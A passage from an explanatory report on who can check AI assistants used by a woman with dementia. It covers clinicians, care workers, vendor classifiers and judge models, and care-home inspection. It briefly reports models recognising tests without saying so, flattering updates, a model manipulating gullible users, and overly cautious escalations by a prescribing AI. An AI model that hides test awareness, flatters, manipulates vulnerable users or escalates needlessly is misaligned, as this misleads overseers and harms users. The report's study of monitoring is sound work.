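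Maureen also needs a way to complain about Colin without going through him. If she tells the assistant that he is stealing from her, it should offer to ring Pat and keep the entry out of his summary. People with dementia quite often accuse relatives of theft by mistake, so Pat should compare the bank statement with the log before she confronts him. If the money has gone, Pat can report him to the Public Guardian or the local council's adult safeguarding team. Maureen should have both numbers on paper by the telephone, in case her complaint is about Pat or the assistant itself. She may not remember any of this when she needs it, so somebody should ask her every month, with Colin out of the room, whether she is happy with how he looks after her money.

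## What clinicians and care workers can check

A pharmacist could probably tell Colin within a minute whether his mother's painkiller is safe with her blood thinner. Clinicians are well placed to review advice about symptoms and medicines, and to assess changes in mood or thinking, which may come from depression, an infection or a side effect. They are no better than anyone else at judging whether Maureen needs more cat food, whether Derek is good company or who should see her messages.

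A few signs belong in both groups. If Maureen starts ordering everything twice, Colin needs to fix the shopping, but her dementia may also be getting worse. Her doctor should know about the change but doesn't need to see the receipts.

Clinicians have very little time to check what an assistant does. If Maureen sees her GP six times a year for ten minutes, they spend one hour together a year. If she talks to the assistant for three hours every afternoon, that comes to nearly 1,100 hours. A doctor who read the transcripts at ten times the speed of the conversations would need about 110 hours a year for this one patient.

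### Remote patient monitoring

Clinics already use remote patient monitoring to check on some patients between appointments. Patients measure their weight, blood pressure or heart rhythm at home, and software alerts the clinic when a reading crosses a limit. Nurses usually look at the alerts first.

Most alerts lead to no further action. *Remote Patient Monitoring and Digital Therapeutics Enhancing the Continuum of Care* describes a 12-week pilot for people with heart failure, in which the software raised 1,322 alerts, very roughly 40 per patient. Nurses had to open the medical record for only 41 of them. They phoned 34 patients, nine of whom needed a change of medicine. Reading the dashboard took 15 to 30 minutes a day for 30 patients, not counting calls.

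*Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* counted a year's work at a monitoring centre. Of the 2,101 times that nurses dealt with a patient's alerts, 77% needed only an administrative step and 7% led to a change of treatment. The work came to 6.2 minutes per patient per month, or about 75 minutes a year, assuming five minutes for each administrative step and ten for each call or message. Nurses can work this fast because a patient's weight can be checked against a limit. A conversation with an AI assistant has no such limit, so a nurse would have to read it.

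Clinics can cut alerts by switching off the ones that make no difference to care. The heart-device clinic in *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* did this within a year, though its nurses still passed a quarter of the alerts they read to a specialist. But with fewer alerts, silence becomes harder to interpret. A nurse in *Feasibility of a noninvasive heart failure telemonitoring system* says "It's dangerous if you don't hear anything from the patient," because the patient may be well or the staff may have set the alert limits wrongly.

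Doctors also override many alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* examined hospital software that flags prescriptions before the pharmacy dispenses them. Doctors left 59% of about 124,000 flagged prescriptions unchanged. When a pharmacist objected, they accepted the objection in 160 of 220 cases. Many of the overrides may have been correct, but the comparison suggests that Maureen's GP would take a call from the pharmacist more seriously than another pop-up.

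Medicare pays American clinics for remote monitoring by the month. Until 2026, a clinic could bill for reviewing readings and talking to the patient only if staff spent at least 20 minutes on it that month. A new code lowered the minimum to ten minutes in January 2026. The readings have to come from a medical device, so a clinic probably could not bill for reading an AI assistant's log.

Trials of remote monitoring for heart failure have had very different results. In a 2010 trial by Chaudhry and colleagues, half of 1,653 American patients phoned an automated system every day with their symptoms and weight. Within six months, 52.3% of them had gone back into hospital or died, compared with 51.5% of the others. In a 2018 trial by Koehler and colleagues, doctors and nurses remotely monitored half of 1,571 German patients around the clock. The death rate was 7.9 per 100 patients a year in that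 half and 11.3 in the other. The trials differed in many ways besides staffing, but readings probably help only if somebody acts on them quickly.

### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

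Training in AI does not seem to eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Only about 70% of participants looked at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

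Checking an assistant's answers to Maureen would be more like a task that Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors in 2025. The doctors could edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before sending them. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and on average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

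The evidence from live consultations is less clear. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations where they saw it and in 19 of 47 where they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in a real clinic that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. Software could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from the notes of doctors who had not. That comparison covered the notes as a whole, so doctors might still have followed an occasional bad assessment.

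*Directional AI Advice* (2026), however, found that doctors' decisions shifted in the direction of a chatbot's advice when patients had access to it before their appointments. The month-long experiment randomised patients' access and covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese public hospital. An assistant that prepares Maureen for her appointment may therefore influence the doctor who is checking it. It would be sensible for the doctor to form a view of her symptoms before reading the assistant's.

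Omissions are especially hard to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but reviewers struggle to notice what is missing. An assistant might tell Maureen the correct dose of ibuprofen, and say nothing false, but never ask about her blood thinner.

Explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* they can make people trust a wrong answer more. A warning from a source other than the AI looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings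 from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

Hiding an AI's doubtful advice can prevent some treatment errors but cause others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 American clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their treatment decisions worse. Withholding those predictions undid much of this harm, but clinicians then undertreated more of the patients who needed help, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as reassurance. This increase occurred only among clinicians new to AI.

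In several of these experiments, a third or more of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Real assistants are probably wrong less often, but a pharmacist who has read 200 good answers may pay little attention to the next one.

### Approval, sampling and alerts

A clinician can approve an action before the assistant takes it, review a sample afterwards, or look only when something raises an alert. Utah has combined all three in a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Throughout the pilot, the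 software must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and pharmacists can do the same.

The state has since made the approval stage longer. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can move on, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The middle stage is less certain, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on only 10% of cases.

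In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They also judged 31% of its escalations on clinical grounds to be overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. The 91% agreement rate could mean that the AI is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Someone could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong renewals to the queue and counting how many the doctors stop.

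A bigger problem for users like Maureen is that the AI checks the patient's identity, the bottle and the pharmacy records, but relies on the patient to report side effects. The reviewing doctor then judges the information the AI gathered. The approved list includes donepezil and memantine, which treat dementia, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If a patient has forgotten last week's nosebleeds and reports none, even a careful doctor will approve the renewal.

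In March 2026, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot. The board's chair told the Associated Press that the board had learned of the launch from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The pilot continued, and by October the state had similar arrangements with other companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

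The right arrangement for Maureen depends on what is being done with her medicine. Changing the dose of her blood thinner needs approval first, because a mistake could cause a bleed or a stroke before anyone read a sample of the assistant's work. Utah's prescription-refill pilots do not let the AI change doses. Approval also has to include a fresh look at the patient, because clinicians often accept plausible suggestions without checking them.

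Sampling suits renewals of a settled medicine and general answers about health, where many users get similar advice and there is time to correct most mistakes. Suppose a shared fault makes ten of every 1,000 renewals dangerous. A random 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If the reviewer notices only one faulty case in three, as the doctors in Biro's study did, the chance of catching the fault falls to about 29%. Larger samples over several months would probably find it. But a single mistake caused by an out-of-date note in Maureen's settings would have only a one in ten chance of being sampled, and even then the reviewer would see it too late to help her.

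Review on alert suits things a machine can measure, such as two evening doses still in the pill dispenser. The pharmacist can ring Maureen or Colin the next morning. Alerts are a poor way to catch bad advice, because the assistant or a second program would have to detect the mistake. Even for missed doses, a lack of alerts may mean the sensor is broken, which a monthly test alert would help the pharmacist notice.

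Whichever arrangement they use, clinicians should record their decisions. *Empowering rural physicians through an AI-assisted intervention for deprescribing in older adults*, a plan for a study on stopping unnecessary medicines, has doctors note whether they adopted each AI suggestion and, if not, why. Such a record would show if a reviewer had approved 400 suggestions in a row, a sign that they may not be checking them.

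Clinicians can also do some of the work once for all users. In *How Can AI Influence Dementia Care?*, Carlson interviews Hillary Lum, a geriatrician who helped a Colorado health system set up its chatbot to recognise questions about memory and answer them from trusted material. An afternoon of such work could help thousands of people, though it would miss faults specific to one user.

### Who answers for a mistake

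Doctors already recommend assistants to people with cognitive impairment. In the study by Meng and colleagues, 15 of the 45 participants used conversational memory trainers, often on a clinician's advice. One doctor in the study liked having human checks in such products because "at least doctors are accountable", but what they are accountable for is unclear.

No court seems to have decided whether a clinician is liable for an assistant that a patient uses at home. In England, a patient suing a doctor for negligence generally has to show that no responsible body of doctors would have acted as that doctor did, and that the failure caused the harm. A GP who suggested an assistant for appointment reminders would probably not be liable, but one who told a woman with dementia to ask it about her doses might be.

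Agreeing to review an assistant carries more risk than recommending one. A pharmacist who agrees to receive Maureen's missed-dose alerts and then ignores one is easier to blame than a pharmacist who never agreed, which gives sensible people a reason to refuse. A short written agreement, such as "missed-dose alerts, weekdays nine to five, and nothing else", would help, and Colin would also know that nobody is checking the alerts on Sunday.

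Professional bodies mostly discuss AI that clinicians use themselves. Britain's General Medical Council and the Federation of State Medical Boards in the United States both hold doctors responsible for the decisions they make with it. The American Medical Association adds that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for the systems' failures. None of this settles what a GP is responsible for when a patient has bought their own assistant.

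Utah has gone further for its pilots by requiring the company to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Patients keep the right to sue. Each prescription is issued under a named doctor's licence, even in the later stages when no doctor reads it first. The patient can then hold someone responsible, but the doctor may have to answer for a prescription they never reviewed.

### Care workers

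A carer who helps Maureen wash and dress for half an hour every morning sees more of her in a week than her GP does in a year. She notices when Tuesday's tablet is still in its compartment, when Maureen has a new bruise, or when Maureen says the assistant told her to stop her water tablets. Maureen may well ask her whether that is right. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) warns that people with dementia may increasingly depend on others to interpret and act on what AI systems tell them, and the carer is the only other person in the house during the morning visit.

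The care worker did not choose the assistant and probably cannot change its settings. Studies of care workers checking AI assistants are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from home-care nurses in Quebec, who have more training and authority than care workers. *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec* reports that some nurses found the monitoring system to be one more platform to manage, with data that did not always match their other records. One nurse said she "just did the bare minimum" when she was covering for colleagues and received alerts about patients she did not know.

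A care worker with six visits before lunch needs one telephone number, answered by a named pharmacist or nurse, rather than another dashboard. She should also be able to pause the assistant's health advice until they answer, without gaining access to Maureen's messages or money. Each pause should create a log entry and an alert to Pat, because carers have their own interests. The log may show, for example, that a half-hour visit lasted ten minutes. Whoever takes the carer's call should tell her what came of it, because if she never hears back about the water tablets, she may not ring about the next problem.

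## What the vendor can monitor, and why it cannot be the only reviewer

If the assistant told Maureen to stop taking her water tablets, her carer can correct that for her with a phone call. Only the vendor can find out whether the assistant gave other users the same advice, and correct it for all of them.

### How vendors screen conversations

Large vendors start with classifiers, small AI models that scan conversations as they happen and flag particular kinds of content. Anthropic can run several at once, each for a different harm, and can add instructions that change how its assistant Claude replies. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its own site, Claude.ai, shows a banner with helplines when a classifier detects talk of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI has added "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from earlier conversations into later ones, to detect patterns that develop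 over time.

A larger model, which researchers call a judge model, can read a whole transcript and grade it against written criteria. In Anthropic's tests for flattery, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges, a second model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades.

Human reviewers see very few of the messages. OpenAI has trained staff check every Trusted Contact notification before it goes out, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that faces millions of messages and cannot keep up.

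Aggregate analysis lets staff look for patterns without reading the diaries. In Anthropic's tool Clio, which the company described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only the groups. To protect privacy, the tool drops groups that come from too few accounts. Staff could use Clio to learn that thousands of people are asking about water tablets, but they would miss an error that affects only one user, such as an assistant that treats a dead brother as alive and coming to tea.

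OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the most detailed public figures. OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of three kinds of risk in a given week. It also used automated grading to compare two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations for each kind of risk.

| Sign of risk | Share of weekly users | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, older version | Newer version |
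|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. Clinicians who graded the same replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the standard for grading replies is open to argument.

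None of these figures is a detection rate. OpenAI does not say what share of risky conversations its systems catch, and Anthropic gives no such figure for its self-harm classifier. OpenAI explains that detection is difficult because a system that catches more of the rare dangerous conversations also flags more harmless ones.

With many users, even a low error rate can produce an unmanageable number of flags. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,500 of every million users are at risk in a given week, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. For every million users, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Across 900 million users, that is roughly ten million flags a week. At five minutes each, the vendor would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. It can set the classifier to flag fewer people, but then the classifier will miss more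 of those in danger, and nobody outside the company knows what threshold it has chosen.

### Finding and repairing a shared fault

A vendor that runs the assistant on its own computers has access to all the assistant's inputs and outputs, as Chan and colleagues point out, although it may choose not to look at them for privacy reasons. No other reviewer can compare so many homes. Suppose an update makes the assistant lose the list of allergies for one user in 10,000. If it happened to Maureen, Colin would probably take it for a one-off and type the list in again. A vendor with a million users would have about a hundred cases and could see that they all began on the same day.

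The vendor could then repair the fault for every user within hours, although a bad update reaches everyone just as fast. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and it estimates that the changes it announced in October 2025 cut substandard replies by 65–80%, depending on the kind of risk. A home-care agency that found a bad habit among its carers would need months of retraining to correct it.

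### Recognising an impaired user

The vendor seldom knows that a user like Maureen has dementia. She opened her account with a name, an email address and a bank card, and no form had a question about her memory. Even users who disclose an impairment may get no protection from doing so, as when Wongbandue told Meta's chatbot that he was confused after a stroke.

Software could try to infer impairment from repeated questions, forgotten words and muddled dates. Vendors already do something similar for age. Anthropic's classifiers flag users who say they are under 18, and in December 2025 the company was developing another to detect subtler signs. The assistant may also infer a good deal about a user without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe the internal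 activity of Claude models in words. The descriptions included traits the model had inferred from context, such as the user's gender or occupation. The researchers did not report on dementia, but a vendor could look for it in the same way.

A classifier that tried to detect cognitive impairment would often be wrong. Someone who asks the same question four times may have dementia, a poor microphone or a first language that the assistant handles badly. Because most users are not impaired, even a fairly accurate classifier could flag more unimpaired people than impaired ones. Restricting people based on such guesses would reverse the legal presumption of capacity. A 45-year-old with a stammer, for example, might find that her assistant had started to speak slowly and would no longer buy her a train ticket.

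Correct guesses also cause problems. A suspected diagnosis is health information, which British and EU law protect more strictly than most personal data, and the user may not have heard it from a doctor yet. Fraudsters would pay for a list of such people. The vendor would therefore have to protect these labels, including from its own training process. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model that learned to identify gullible users gave them harmful encouragement.

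A setting that Maureen or Colin switches on avoids most of these problems, but it leaves out people whose families have not yet realised how much help they need. For them, the assistant could respond to what the person does without deciding why they are doing it. If anyone asks three times in an hour whether they have taken their evening tablet, the assistant can suggest looking in the pillbox or ringing the pharmacy.

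Vendors' published safeguards also concentrate on suicide, psychosis and emotional attachment. Anthropic has a procedure for safety concerns that users or third parties report, and Pat could try it if she heard about the water tablets. But Anthropic describes it in terms of assessing suicide risk, so her message might not lead to any action.

### How accurate judge models are

When rating how chatbots respond to suicide risk, judge models agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and four language models rated chatbots' behaviour in 90 simulated conversations. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models' agreement with the clinicians' consensus was between 0.77 and 0.82. *A clinically validated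 framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found a higher correlation between a judge model's ratings and a person's (0.49) than between two people's (0.41), though neither is strong.

For oversight, the cases the judges miss matter more than their average performance. In Bentley's study, when the clinicians' consensus was that a chatbot's behaviour had high potential for harm, the worst rating, the judges gave a different rating 15–23% of the time. All the researchers work for Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

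A vendor may prefer to quote raw agreement, which can make a judge look better than it is. If 85 of 100 replies are harmless, a judge that passes every reply agrees with the experts 85% of the time but catches none of the 15 harmful ones. The judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026) agreed with experts on 78–87% of samples but scored only 0.33–0.39 after correction for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement overstated performance by 33–41 percentage points for all 21 judge models it tested.

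The choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 messages in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations, and then each graded all of them. The three agreed well on whether a conversation contained a crisis (0.80) and poorly on empathy (0.24), where a judge can mistake flattery for kindness. On the safety of advice, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 1.5% of replies and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 15.3%, so a vendor could cut its reported failure rate about tenfold just by changing the judge. Gemini also scored its own replies almost a full point higher, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other two judges did. The study cannot establish which model graded best, because it compared them with only one person, a psychologist from the Keemans' own laboratory, which has built a rival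 judge.

How well a judge does on one task is also a poor guide to how well it will do on another. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) compared three judges at assessing replies to people with psychosis and found that a larger Gemini model was the best, with a score of 0.75. They deliberately chose judges that had not written any of the replies.

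A judge may also share the blind spots of the model it judges. If both have wrongly learned that a particular painkiller is safe with Maureen's blood thinner, the judge will approve the dangerous advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, the models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The paper also found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company.

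Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a model family judge itself, and suggest combining several judges. That helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. On a general test, each identified the better of two replies 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

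panel's worth = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the panel is equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. On a set of comparisons about safety, the three judges were right only 71% of the time on average, and the panel was equivalent to slightly fewer independent judges than that 1.4.

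Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth on the general test from 1.9 judges to 3.8, because the small models made different mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 71% of the safety comparisons, compared with 68% for the three leading models, but it did slightly worse than them on the general test. Another language model therefore offers only a limited second opinion. A pharmacist who reads 50 answers about blood thinners is slower, but may catch a mistake that every model on the panel makes.

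### Why testing before release is not enough

Vendors test a model before they release it, but a model that behaves well in tests may not behave well with people like Maureen. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that has learned to take care with a teenager in despair may not take the same care with a cheerful retired cook who wants a second evening tablet.

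In Anthropic's December 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied widely with the test. The model, which newer ones have since overtaken, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of self-harm, and in 86% of longer simulated conversations. Anthropic also had it continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun. It responded appropriately in 91% of those about mental-health struggles or self-harm, but in the conversations used to test whether it would correct earlier flattery, it did so only 10% of the time. Anthropic had not picked out conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. Still, the company saw significant room for improvement, and thought the result reflected a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. That trade-off works against Maureen, who talks to a warm assistant for three hours every afternoon.

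Realistic simulated users are hard to create. Bentley and colleagues instructed theirs to be more or less open about suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of that openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. Convincingly simulating someone who forgets how the conversation started is probably harder still. The conversations in the study also lasted at most 20 turns.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* found no examples of this in its simulated conversations. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test internally without saying so, which a reader of the transcript would miss. Lindsey expects this kind of problem to grow as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and wants monitors to inspect a model's internal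 activity directly. With a closed model, only the vendor can do this or give others the access they need to do it.

### Assistants without a monitoring vendor

If an open model ran on the PC in the spare room, no company's classifiers or reviewers would monitor it. Maureen's grandson would have to run the monitoring software himself, and Chan and colleagues note that some people will not bother.

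A judge that runs at home could fill part of the gap. The Keemans' free model runs on the owner's computer, so no transcript has to leave the house. In their tests it detected 92% of crises, measured against a target they had built from ratings by other models and their psychologist. The grandson could set it to alert Pat. But he would then in effect be the vendor, able to switch off the judge and responsible for fixing it when it broke, and he would have no other homes to compare with.

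When one company builds a product on another's model, each can also leave the monitoring to the other. Anthropic describes its self-harm classifier and banner as features of Claude.ai. A family buying an AI companion that another company built on Claude should ask which company, if either, is watching for emergencies.

### The vendor's conflict of interest

Someone who talks to an assistant for three hours a day is a good customer, whether the vendor earns money from subscriptions or advertising. If she stops seeing her friends and talks for five hours, she looks like a better customer. Finding faults can be expensive for the vendor. A family whose mother collapses in June has a stronger case if the vendor's records show that it knew about the advice on water tablets in March. The nursing homes that failed to report falls had a similar incentive.

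Vendors can reply that a scandal costs far more than a few extra hours of use can earn, and that lawsuits punish companies that don't look for faults. This argument has some merit. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI has also consulted more than 170 clinicians and published figures that attracted unwelcome attention. Anthropic chose to publish its own 10% score.

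The evidence that the resulting safeguards work is less reassuring. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test of teenagers' safety by the American non-profit Common Sense Media. OpenAI disputes the findings, and some of the prompts may not have warranted an alert, so two in 450 is not a detection rate. In a separate assessment, Common Sense Media praised Claude's crisis resources but advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support, because it often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer them elsewhere. Anthropic restricts Claude.ai to adults, but Claude's near-perfect scores on single messages gave no reason to expect that verdict.

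Reputation and lawsuits also restrain vendors only when somebody notices a harm and traces it to the product. The parents who sued OpenAI had found their son's conversations. Nobody is likely to sue over a fourth bag of cat food, or even realise that the assistant is the reason Maureen no longer rings Pat. Even a death does not always bring quick change. Meta's Billie persona was still proposing dates four months after Wongbandue died. Outside pressure has probably made vendors more careful about suicide and children, but there is much less reason to expect it to protect an older adult from a slow or private harm.

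### What buyers should demand

Colin cannot negotiate with a company that has hundreds of millions of customers. A council or care-home chain that buys assistants for 5,000 people can, and it should ask for four things in the contract:

- Disclosed detection rates. For each harm the vendor claims to monitor, the buyer should learn what share of planted test cases the system caught, what share of its alerts were false alarms, and how many cases the test included. A system that catches 18 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.
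- Notice of model changes. Two weeks would give a reviewer time to put the same 30 questions to the old and new versions. Urgent repairs cannot wait that long, so the vendor should announce them the same day and say what had gone wrong.
- An impaired-user mode. The user or their representative should switch it on, and should be able to set the rules for each task separately. The mode should remove romantic personas, hold firm on medicines when the user objects, and send alerts about more than suicide to reviewers the family has named. The vendor should keep these users' ratings out of its training data.
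- Exportable logs. A family should be able to download the whole record in a format that other software can read, including every flag the vendor's classifiers raised and what the vendor did about it. Pat could then give the health answers to a pharmacist, and Colin could change products without losing the evidence.

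## How care homes are inspected and how much inspection finds

A council can put those four demands in its contract, but it still depends on the vendor for honest answers. Care homes have a similar conflict of interest, and many of their residents cannot complain. Governments therefore send inspectors who can demand changes. England and the United States have inspected care homes long enough for researchers to check how much inspectors find and whether care improves.

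### The Care Quality Commission in England

Suppose Maureen's dementia gets worse and Colin starts looking at care homes. By law, every home he considers must be registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England. The owner must list each place where it provides care.

Until 2021 the CQC set a maximum gap between inspections based on the last rating. It has since dropped fixed intervals, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024). The CQC now uses whistleblowers' reports, safeguarding alerts and feedback from people who use the service to help decide where to inspect next.

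Care homes usually get no warning of a visit. Supported living schemes may get 48 hours' notice, depending on how they are organised, according to the Milton Keynes Adults Handbook's *Service Inspections (where the Single Assessment Framework does not yet apply)*. CQC's *How we inspect services* describes the steps of a full inspection. The inspector first reads what the CQC already holds on the home and asks outside professionals for their views. At the home, the inspector talks to residents, visitors and staff, reads records, and checks the building and equipment. The manager hears the main findings, but not the rating, if possible before the inspector leaves. The owner can then challenge factual errors in a draft before the CQC publishes the report.

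Inspectors have a separate method for residents who cannot describe their care. They watch these residents, for example in the lounge, and note each one's mood, whether anything engages them and how staff treat them. Under CQC's *Short observational framework for inspection*, these notes count towards a judgement only if other evidence supports them. This rule prevents an inspector from condemning a home because of one bad mealtime, but it also means that an inspector who sees a carer ignore a resident for half an hour needs supporting evidence from a care plan, a relative or another member of staff.

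The CQC asks whether a home is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. It grades each as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate, and combines the grades into an overall rating. It can issue warnings, stop a home from taking new residents, prosecute the owner or cancel the registration, which closes the home. As of July 2024, social care services rated inadequate had waited an average of 132 days for their next inspection.

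### Surveys of American nursing homes

Medicare and Medicaid pay for much of the care in American nursing homes. To receive that money, a home needs a state licence and must pass regular inspections, called surveys, which state inspectors carry out under federal rules. No home should go more than 15 months without a standard survey, and the average gap between surveys in each state should be 12 months. Inspectors arrive unannounced, and anyone who tips off a home can be fined under federal law.

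A team that includes a nurse spends several days at the home. Each inspector starts with about eight residents and interviews those who can answer questions. Inspectors observe the others and contact some of their relatives. The team then picks a smaller group to investigate in depth. Inspectors also watch staff give at least 25 doses of medicine. If staff make mistakes in 5% or more of those doses, the home has a "deficiency", the official term for a failure to meet a standard.

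When a resident cannot tell an inspector how an incident affected them, the inspector asks how a reasonable person in the resident's position would have reacted. So if a carer mocks a woman while undressing her, the inspector can record serious harm even if the woman laughed along or forgot it within minutes.

Inspectors grade each deficiency by how many residents it affects and how much harm it does or could do. The top level, "immediate jeopardy", covers serious injury or death and situations likely to cause them. The home must submit a plan to correct each significant deficiency. If it does not comply, the government can fine it, and must stop paying for new admissions after three months and end all payments after six. Inspectors survey up to 88 of the country's worst homes about every six months under a special programme.

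Families see a rating of one to five stars on the Care Compare website. The rating starts from the inspection results, then moves up or down based on staffing and measures such as falls, many of which the homes report themselves. The inspection stars compare a home only with others in its state. The best 10% get five stars and the worst 20% get one, however good or bad the state's homes are as a group.

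### Complaints, ombudsmen and lay visitors

Between routine inspections, regulators rely on people to contact them. The CQC does not settle most individual complaints, but it can inspect in response to them, and it passes reports of possible abuse to the local safeguarding team. It aims to refer 95% of the most urgent cases within two working days if they have not already reached that team. CQC's *Quarterly update* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, reports that it referred 90.3% in that time in January 2026. American state agencies must also investigate complaints, and must visit within days if a resident may be in immediate danger.

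A home whose residents cannot complain and have few visitors may generate no complaints, however bad it is. Since the CQC uses complaints to decide which homes to inspect next, such a home could wait the longest.

Ombudsmen and lay visitors partly fill this gap. Every American state has a long-term care ombudsman programme, whose staff and trained volunteers visit homes, talk to residents and take up their complaints. They normally need the consent of the resident or the resident's representative to act, and they cannot fine anybody. But a volunteer who visits every month may notice changes that an annual inspector could not, such as a cheerful resident no longer coming down to lunch.

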